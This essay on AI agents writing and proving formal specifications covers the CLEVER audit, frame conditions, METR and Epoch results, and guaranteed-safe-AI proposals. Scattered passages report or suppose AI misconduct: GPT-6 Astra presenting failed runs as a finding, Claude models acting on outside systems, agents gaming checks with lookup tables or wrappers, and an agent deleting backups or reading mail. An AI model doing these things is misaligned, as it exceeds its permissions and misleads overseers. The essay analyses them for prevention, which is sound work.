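In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result rose from 1 problem to 59. The agents also had better tools and more time than the earlier models, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

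The researchers found that in most of the problems the agents failed, the model's specification was reasonable but not equivalent to the human one, and often the human one was wrong. The agents found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 human specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed each one and accepted them all. Four further problems were impossible because of other faults in the benchmark, and two of these depended on open questions in mathematics, such as the Collatz conjecture.

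Sosso and colleagues put Claude's success rate at 96.2% when they left out only those four problems and let the agents prove programs against specifications the agents had written themselves. This figure is less certain than the 59, because the agents also judged whether their specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable. The problems are also short, self-contained functions adapted from a well-known 2021 set, and specifying them is very different from specifying a kernel or a cloud service.

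On 13 problems, the English description had two sensible readings, and the model and the human author had chosen different ones, so neither specification was wrong. Most of these differences concerned how a function should handle unusual inputs, such as values outside its normal range. Sosso and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatches by giving the agents guidelines and examples. With these, Claude wrote 157 valid specifications, up from 147, but 56 matched the human ones, down from 59. They then asked Claude for every admissible reading of the problems that remained. Of the 290 specifications it produced, only 15 matched.

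A better model might not do better here, because the description lacks the answer. An engineer would ask the customer, but none of these runs allowed questions.

Verina, another Lean benchmark, scores specifications more flexibly. As Sosso and colleagues describe it, an AI prover first tries to compare the model's specification with the reference, but it rarely reaches a verdict. Verina then uses test cases and randomly generated inputs. This is easier to carry out than a proof of equivalence, but less conclusive. Verina's reference specifications have faults too. In the WybeCoder experiments, models could answer a problem by proving that no program could meet its specification, and all but one of the models did so for the same number of problems, 12. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 11.)

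### Specifications that are empty or too weak

An example shows how a specification can look right and still fail to do its job. A bank wants a program for withdrawals. If the account holds enough money, the program must subtract the amount from the balance. Otherwise it must refuse and leave the balance alone. Here are three faulty attempts to specify this:

| Specification | Which programs meet it? |
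|---|---|
| The new balance is at most the old balance | Many wrong ones, including one that always empties the account |
| If balance − amount < 0, the program refuses | All of them, if the amounts are natural numbers in Lean |
| amount ≤ balance, and the new balance is balance − amount | None |

The first is too weak because it is true of the program the bank wants but also of programs that would ruin the bank's customers.

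The second specification is empty because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. They cannot be negative, so Lean defines 5 − 8 as 0. The condition "balance − amount < 0" is therefore never true, and every program meets the specification. A model could prove in one line that the bank's program meets it, even if the program never refuses an overdraft.

The third specification uses "and" where it needs "if … then". When a customer with 5 in the account asks to withdraw 8, "amount ≤ balance" is false whatever the program does, so no program can meet the specification. This mistake is common. Sosso and colleagues found it in 15 of CLEVER's human-written specifications. Of the 80 faulty ones, 48 had errors in how the author expressed the idea in Lean. Claude's faulty specifications almost never had this problem. Most of them left out a requirement, as the first bank specification does, and so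 allowed too much.

A specification that no program can meet sounds harmless, since nobody can prove a program against it. But it can defeat a scoring method. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if

for every program f: f meets the first on every input if and only if f meets the second on every input.

Suppose one specification is the third bank specification and the other requires the new balance to be both 1 and 2. No program meets either of them, so both sides of the "if and only if" are always false, and the equivalence is true even though the specifications are unrelated. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring, for each specification, a program that provably meets it, which would rule this out.

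### Checking a specification without a second specification to trust

Test cases are the simplest way to check a specification. If withdrawing 30 from a balance of 100 should leave 70, the specification should accept 70. Trying to withdraw 8 from a balance of 5 should leave 5, because the withdrawal is refused. The third specification rejects 5, so this test shows that it is wrong. Tests that use only correct answers can't show that a specification is too weak, because a weak specification accepts all of them.

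Mutation covers that case by having a tool slightly change a correct result or program and check whether the specification rejects it. If the tool changes 70 to 69, the first specification still accepts the result, so it must be missing something. The second specification accepts any number, including 69.

Another method is to prove statements that ought to follow from the specification. Withdrawing nothing should leave the balance unchanged, and withdrawing 10 and then 20 should have the same effect as withdrawing 30 if the account holds enough. Neither follows from the first specification. The seL4 team did this on a large scale when it proved integrity and confidentiality from the kernel's abstract specification. A model can now write such proofs, but a person still has to think of the consequences that matter, or at least recognise them in a list a model suggests.

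CLEVER shows how much these methods can differ in what they find. Sosso and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues had earlier tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs.

| Method | Specifications or problems flagged as faulty, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| Testing the specifications on generated inputs | 18 |
| Trying to prove a program against them (Claude) | 44 |
| Comparing them with specifications that Claude wrote independently | 80 |

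The middle row matters most for anyone who uses a proof to decide when work is finished. On 34 of the problems with faulty specifications, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. The proofs were correct, so someone who saw only that the checker had accepted the work would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Writing a second specification independently worked best, and with AI it takes little effort. RATP did something similar for Line 14 when its own team modelled the safety functions again in a different notation. But two versions can share a mistake, especially if related models write both, and when they differ somebody has to decide which is right. A person therefore still has to read the specification, but can start with the points of disagreement instead of reading everything with equal care.

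### Specifications inside a program

Some specifications need less human attention than this. To prove a property of a large program, a tool needs a specification for each function and invariants for the loops. These serve only to help prove a goal that somebody has already stated, so a tool can check them by whether the proof succeeds. seL4's executable specification served a similar purpose, linking the abstract specification to the C code.

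Models are already good at writing such specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) presents an agent that writes them for C code, including real projects. With its specifications, a verification tool proved 604 of 811 goals (74%). The general-purpose agent Codex did fairly well, but the tool proved fewer goals with its specifications. An older system, SpecGen, changed the source code of two projects, Contiki and Atomthreads, while adding specifications, so its results for them were invalid because any proofs would have been about a different program. A script that compares the code before and after can prevent this, just as it can protect a theorem from being changed.

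*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) is about writing proof harnesses, which are small programs that call the code under test and describe the inputs it may receive. A verification tool can miss real bugs if the harness allows too few inputs, and it reports bugs that can never occur if the harness allows impossible ones. The researchers therefore combined a coding agent with two independent checks, one for each kind of error. In a small study of the widely used software curl and libuv, the resulting harnesses let existing tools find faults that were already known. The study therefore shows that the method can work, but not how many new faults it would find.

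### What has become cheap and what has not

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the closest AI counterpart to Line 14, a project by Tobias Philipp. A coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK for security software, including encryption algorithms and the protocol that protects web traffic. Philipp supervised the agent but wrote none of the code. The automatic prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Line 14 had 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 obligations, though the two counts come from different tools and are not strictly comparable. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the software by hand would have.

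Several critical defects nevertheless escaped the proofs, as happened with CompCert and lean-zip, although writing the proved part now takes very little time. When a team spends years on a proof, people read the specification many times, and the seL4 team corrected hundreds of faults in its specifications while working on the proof. When an agent finishes in a few days, people have far fewer chances to notice that something is missing. Teams that use agents will probably have to set aside time to read the specification, which people used to do as part of the proof.

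In the best documented cases, the time needed to prove a theorem that has already been stated correctly has fallen from months to days, and there is little doubt that the proofs are valid. It is less clear how often agents succeed on large, old developments such as seL4, where the published scores come from weaker systems and fall steeply as proofs get longer. Models can also draft specifications of small functions that are about as good as the human-written ones in CLEVER, and perhaps better, given how many faults the models found in the human-written ones.

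Deciding what a system should do has not become much easier. An agent could quickly draft an abstract model like the one for the Roissy shuttle and list the ambiguities it found in the documents, but the customer would still have to resolve them, and someone who understands railways would still have to read the result.

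## Which AI tasks share the features of the industrial cases

Some AI tasks already have a formal specification or could be given one in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to begin writing one for others. The table shows which of the four features shared by Line 14, seL4 and AWS are present in each of eight tasks that people might give an AI system. It omits the three features that mostly affect how much work a proof takes, since AI has greatly reduced that work.

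| Task | Discrete states? | Exact failure? | Environment people can list? | Who settles the requirements? | What a tool can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes: only the proof checker matters | Whoever stated the theorem | Everything |
| Making a routine faster | Yes | Yes: an output changes | Mostly: compiler and processor | Nobody needs to, if the old routine is right | That outputs stay the same |
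| Translating code | Mostly | Yes, once someone decides which behavior counts | Partly: clocks, files, other libraries | The program's owner, where the old program is wrong | Functions that only compute a result |
| Changing an access policy | Yes | Yes: the wrong person gains or loses access | Mostly: lists of staff and groups | The owner of the data | Who gains and who loses access |
| Adding a feature to a web application | Partly | Sometimes: one customer sees another's data | No: users and browsers vary | The product's owner, often after trying it | Permissions, stored data, old functions |
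| Writing a literature review | No | Only in details, such as a misquotation | No | An editor or the readers | Quotations and search records |
| Giving medical advice | No | Sometimes: an overdose | No | Doctor and patient, who may disagree | Dose limits, known drug interactions |
| Open-ended research | No | No | No | Nobody, until there are results | Calculations, proofs and code along the way |

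### When the old version is the specification

Optimisation and translation rank high because a working program already exists. For a routine that someone wants to run faster, the specification takes one line:

for every permitted input x: new(x) = old(x)

Nobody has to explain what the routine is for. Speed needs a separate test, because it depends on the actual processor and people normally measure it.

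Suppose the customer asks for a routine that takes half as long on 1,000 sample inputs. An agent that can see the samples could store their answers in a table and look them up. The new routine would agree with the old one on every input and pass the timing test, but it would be no faster on anything else. To prevent this, the customer can decide in advance how to draw the samples, and draw them only when the work is done. Encryption carries a further risk, because a routine with the right outputs may take longer for some secret keys than for others, and an attacker who times it can learn something about the key.

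An access policy can't simply match its old version, since the point is to change it. But the specification can limit the change. If a company wants contractors to be able to read project plans, it might write, for every user u, action a and document d:

if u is a contractor, a is "read" and d is a project plan, then new(u, a, d) = allow; otherwise new(u, a, d) = old(u, a, d)

The second half is a frame condition. Without it, an agent could satisfy the request by letting everyone do everything.

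The specification still has a mistake. Suppose the old policy refuses every request from a suspended user. The specification's first half makes no exception for suspended contractors, so the new policy must let them read project plans, and a checker would reject an agent's work if it sensibly kept them out. The data's owner might miss this in the formula but would probably notice it in a list of the people about to gain access.

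### Carving out a part

The other four tasks need a person's judgment at the end, but a tool can check some of the work first. For example, if a web shop wants to let customers save items for later, its engineers can require that only the customer who saved an item can see it, and that saving an item never changes the basket or the price. A tool can check both requirements, so the owner no longer needs to look for leaked data. The owner still has to try the feature or watch people use it to judge whether customers will find the button or want the feature.

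For a literature review, the editor can fix the databases, search terms and dates in advance. A script can then confirm that every paper the search returned has a recorded decision, that every cited paper exists, and that every quotation appears in its source. An agent could pass these checks by marking every paper "excluded, irrelevant" and writing nothing, much like the sorting routine that returns an empty list. Requiring a minimum number of papers would not help much, because the editor wants a fair account of the papers that matter.

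Medical advice has some precise limits, such as maximum doses that depend on weight and age, and drugs that must not be combined. A tool can check each recommendation against tables of these limits, as the railway engineers did with track data. But a system that always replies "see a doctor" would pass every such check, and so would one that recommends a safe dose of the wrong drug. A regulator also has the authority to set the maximum dose, but only the patient can decide whether three more months of life are worth the side effects.

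Open-ended research has the smallest checkable part at the start, and that part grows as the work goes on. A researcher must first choose a hypothesis and an experiment. A tool can then check that the analysis code does what the plan requires.

### Translating a date library

Translation is worth working through in full because it looks like an easy case. Suppose a company has a library in C for calculating with dates, and wants an agent to rewrite it in Rust. The library covers the years 1950 to 2150 and returns an error outside them. It has three functions: add_months moves a date forward or back by a number of months, parse turns a text into a date, and today returns the current date. The company stores a copy of the old code where the agent cannot edit it, and writes this specification:

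1. For every date d in the range and every whole number n from −1,200 to 1,200: new_add_months(d, n) = old_add_months(d, n).
2. For every text t of up to ten characters: new_parse(t) = old_parse(t).
3. For every clock reading c and every set of time-zone rules z: new_today(c, z) = old_today(c, z).
4. Every call returns, and changes nothing outside the library's own memory.

"Equal" includes errors, so if the old version reports that a date is out of range, the new one must too. The two versions may store dates differently, for instance as a count of days or as year, month and day, so the comparison is between the dates that the stored values represent. The third clause treats the clock and the time zone as inputs. Otherwise two correct versions could disagree because one ran just before midnight and the other just after. The fourth clause combines a liveness property with a frame condition.

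A computer can test add_months on every possible input. The range has 73,414 dates and n has 2,401 possible values, so there are about 176 million cases, and a test that covers every case is as good as a proof. Testing every input isn't feasible for parse. There are about 1.2 × 10²¹ texts of ten basic characters, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 37,000 years, so the agent has to supply a proof.

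The check would catch ordinary mistakes. Adding one month to 31 January 2027 gives 31 February, which doesn't exist. The old library returns 28 February, the last day of the month. A translation that carried the three extra days into March would return 3 March, and the tool would report this input as a counterexample.

A less convenient case is 29 February 2096 plus 48 months. The programmers of the old library forgot that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the library returns 29 February 2100, a date that doesn't exist. Under the specification, the new library must return the same date, and an agent that corrected the error would fail. The company has to decide whether to keep the bug. Keeping it for now may be sensible if other systems already hold dates that the old library calculated. Otherwise, the company can add an exception to the first clause that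 requires the new library to return 28 February 2100 where the old one returns 29 February 2100.

The specification also rests on several environment assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The C code has one definite meaning | C leaves some operations undefined, such as a signed calculation that overflows, so the old version may behave differently under another compiler |
| Both versions use the same time-zone rules | A government abolishes summer time, and an update reaches the operating system's copy of the rules but not the copy inside the new library |
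| Programs call the library one call at a time | Two calls made together overwrite each other's data in one of the versions |
| The compilers translate both versions faithfully | A compiler has a bug |

The time-zone assumption is the most likely to cause trouble. The check would pass on the day of the translation, but the two versions would start giving different results months later, even though nobody had changed either program.

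Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent might have written a few lines of Rust that call the old C library and return its answers. This would satisfy every clause of the specification but defeat the purpose of the rewrite. The company can rule this out by building the new version on a machine without the old code. The company would still not know whether the new library is fast enough or whether its own programmers can maintain it. Other programs may also depend on details the specification left out, such as the exact wording of an error message.

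### What an agent should leave alone

An agent with access to a server can change whatever its permissions allow, so it needs a frame condition far more than a textbook sorting function, which can affect little besides its output. Most instructions to agents don't include one. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free 50 gigabytes of disk space. Deleting the customers' backups would achieve that. The administrator wouldn't think to mention the backups, and would expect a human colleague to leave them alone. Current models often leave them alone too, but the stated goal doesn't require it.

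A specification can rule out side effects by adding "and change nothing else". In TLA+ this takes one clause, because the specification has declared every variable. A working server has no such list, and its log files change every second regardless of what the agent does. For a server, it is more practical to list what the agent may change, such as the files in one temporary folder, then compare the rest of the disk before and after the task, excluding a few places such as the logs.

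Such a comparison can miss harmful actions. The agent could stop the payment service for an hour and start it again, and the two snapshots would match. To forbid this, the administrator needs an invariant that holds throughout the work. Reading doesn't change the snapshots either, so an agent could look through private mail and still pass the check. Secrecy requires a different kind of property, as the seL4 team found.

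Effects outside the server are harder still, because nobody can take a snapshot of other people's computers or recall an email. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models acted on outside systems in ways they should not have, with minimal real-world impact. For such effects, limiting what the agent can do is better than checking afterwards what it did. An agent without internet access, for example, cannot submit a form. But permissions are coarse, and an agent that has to submit one particular form usually needs access that would let it submit others. Drexler's idea of a bounded task includes permissible side effects, which seem to be the part people most often leave unwritten.

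### How well AI does with and without a clear check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a 10-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 10 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in the autumn, reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 110 days, or roughly tenfold in a year.

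Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that METR's tests used 222 tasks from its earlier set and 36 harder ones. In programming and optimisation, the researchers often could not find experts who did better than the best models. The models' lead shrank quickly when a task involved choosing a research direction, judging someone else's work, or making a decision without being able to check it soon.

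In one of these tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities. The researchers found none of the tests informative enough to use. The models kept producing familiar tests with automatic scoring, even when asked for something else. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

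A proof checker applies the same standard to every proof, but a second AI system that reviews work in place of a missing specification may be less accurate when a more capable model did the work. When a model graded tasks designed by a weaker model, its grades agreed fairly well with the researchers' own, but they were too high when the designer was at least as strong as the grader. Opus 5.5 rated some of GPT-6 Astra's tasks 0.2 points above the human grade on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Antipov.

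These figures have weaknesses. For 31 of the 36 new tasks, specialists estimated how long a person would need, because timing experts over hundreds of hours costs too much. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do, and people graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The paper counts this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a badly cluttered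 graphic. It usually made an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. So models that perform about equally on tests that are easy to score can differ a good deal on ordinary work.

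One of the October failures shows how separating out the checkable part of a task can help. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Deciding whether an experiment is worth running takes judgment, but "every run returns an answer" is a one-line condition that a script can check. That check would have caught the mistake before it reached the conclusions.

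Data from inside AI companies point the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably overstate the effect of checkability, because real work also differs from benchmarks in other ways, such as having instructions that assume knowledge of the company. A messy task can also still have a clear check.

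### Hard to do and hard to check

It is easy to run these two difficulties together, since many tasks have both.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | Sorting a list | Writing a plausible summary of a long report |
| **Hard to do** | Proving a famous conjecture | Choosing a research programme for the next ten years |

The METR results help to separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of whether its completion can be checked. In one test, models judged critiques of philosophical arguments. Antipov reports that the best models did better than the estimated level of experts given five minutes, but no public model matched experts given fifteen. The same generation of models completes many checkable tasks that take a person more than a day. If length were the main obstacle, these models should also match experts on a fifteen-minute task.

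The most likely explanation is training. Developers can run a program or check a proof and reward the model for success thousands of times, whereas it may take months of experiments to learn whether a research idea was good. A clear check therefore makes models better at the task, and it also lets people accept the result without redoing the work.

A task can have one of these benefits without the other. Models may well learn to write excellent literature reviews, through better training or human feedback, but the reviews would still have no test of completion. Readers would have to trust the model on its record, as they trust a good doctor, and would find out about a lapse late or never. Conversely, OpenAI's model made no progress on most of the mathematical problems it attempted, but when an answer includes a Lean proof of the right statement, readers can accept it without knowing how often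 the model fails.

### Could people specify the safety of AI itself?

Some researchers want to go well beyond checking individual tasks and prove that an AI system will not do harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

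Dalrymple and colleagues' case against relying on tests resembles the old case for proving programs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Anyone relying on tests also has to assume that the future will be like the past. If a self-driving car covered a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (Even this is weak evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time.) But if human drivers learn that such cars always give way and start driving more aggressively around them, the figure no longer applies.

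A delivery robot illustrates the alternative. It moves at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. The specification is that it must stop before it touches anyone. In the world model, people run at no more than 3 metres per second, so someone running straight at the robot covers at most 1.5 metres in half a second. If the robot reacts instantly and always starts braking when a person is 1.75 metres away, it meets the specification.

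The model assumes that people may run at the delivery robot. Hardly anyone does, so the model is wrong about how people usually behave, but it errs in the safe direction. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of conservative model wherever it is feasible. Assumptions that err in the other direction are the weak point. If a wet floor halved the robot's braking, it would need 3.5 metres, and the proof for a dry floor would not apply.

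In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal guarantees will not cover the dangers people fear most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only through a model and measurements of initial conditions. Proving that an AI system's output could not help create a dangerous pathogen would require a model of human biology far more detailed than any that exists. Dickson does not expect better AI to remove this obstacle soon, because skill at proving theorems does not supply the missing knowledge of the world. Outsiders would also find such a guarantee hard to confirm. They can rerun the seL4 proofs on a laptop, but they would have to inspect a laboratory before they could trust a proof about it.

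The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this. It requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but not to be perfect, and it accepts bounds on probability where a proof is out of reach. For example, a model can set an upper bound on how fast pedestrians run without predicting where each one will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that "harm" is hard to formalise. When no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several together or a probability distribution over them.

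However, if a conservative model overstates the danger, the verifier will reject safe systems, and it might reject every safe design for a general-purpose assistant. Suppose the delivery robot could also talk. Its words might persuade someone to stop taking their medicine, and there is no limit like a maximum running speed on what a sentence can lead a person to do. A cautious model would have to forbid speech, and any other model would need facts about psychology that nobody has. Dickson's argument is stronger on this point.

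The opposite is true of narrow physical systems, as the railways were the first to show. When CLEARSY's engineers proved that the design of New York's Line 7 rules out collisions, they had a specification, a model of trains, equipment and staff, and a proof that connected them. The method does not depend on who or what designed the controller, so an AI system could propose one, and the same kind of proof could show whether it is safe.

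The verifier has improved most visibly since 2024, because agents can now write long proofs, but faster proving does not answer Dickson's main objection. The large AI-written proofs of 2026 concern compilers, encryption, compression and textbook algorithms. They contain no world model of the kind the 2024 proposal calls for, because the programs they describe process numbers and text, and the theorems do not cover those programs' effects on people.

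The proposal also needs someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues write that this decision should ideally come from collective deliberation. RATP could decide for one metro line because it ordered the system and would run it. A general-purpose assistant has users in many countries with different laws and ideas of harm, and none of them can decide for the rest.
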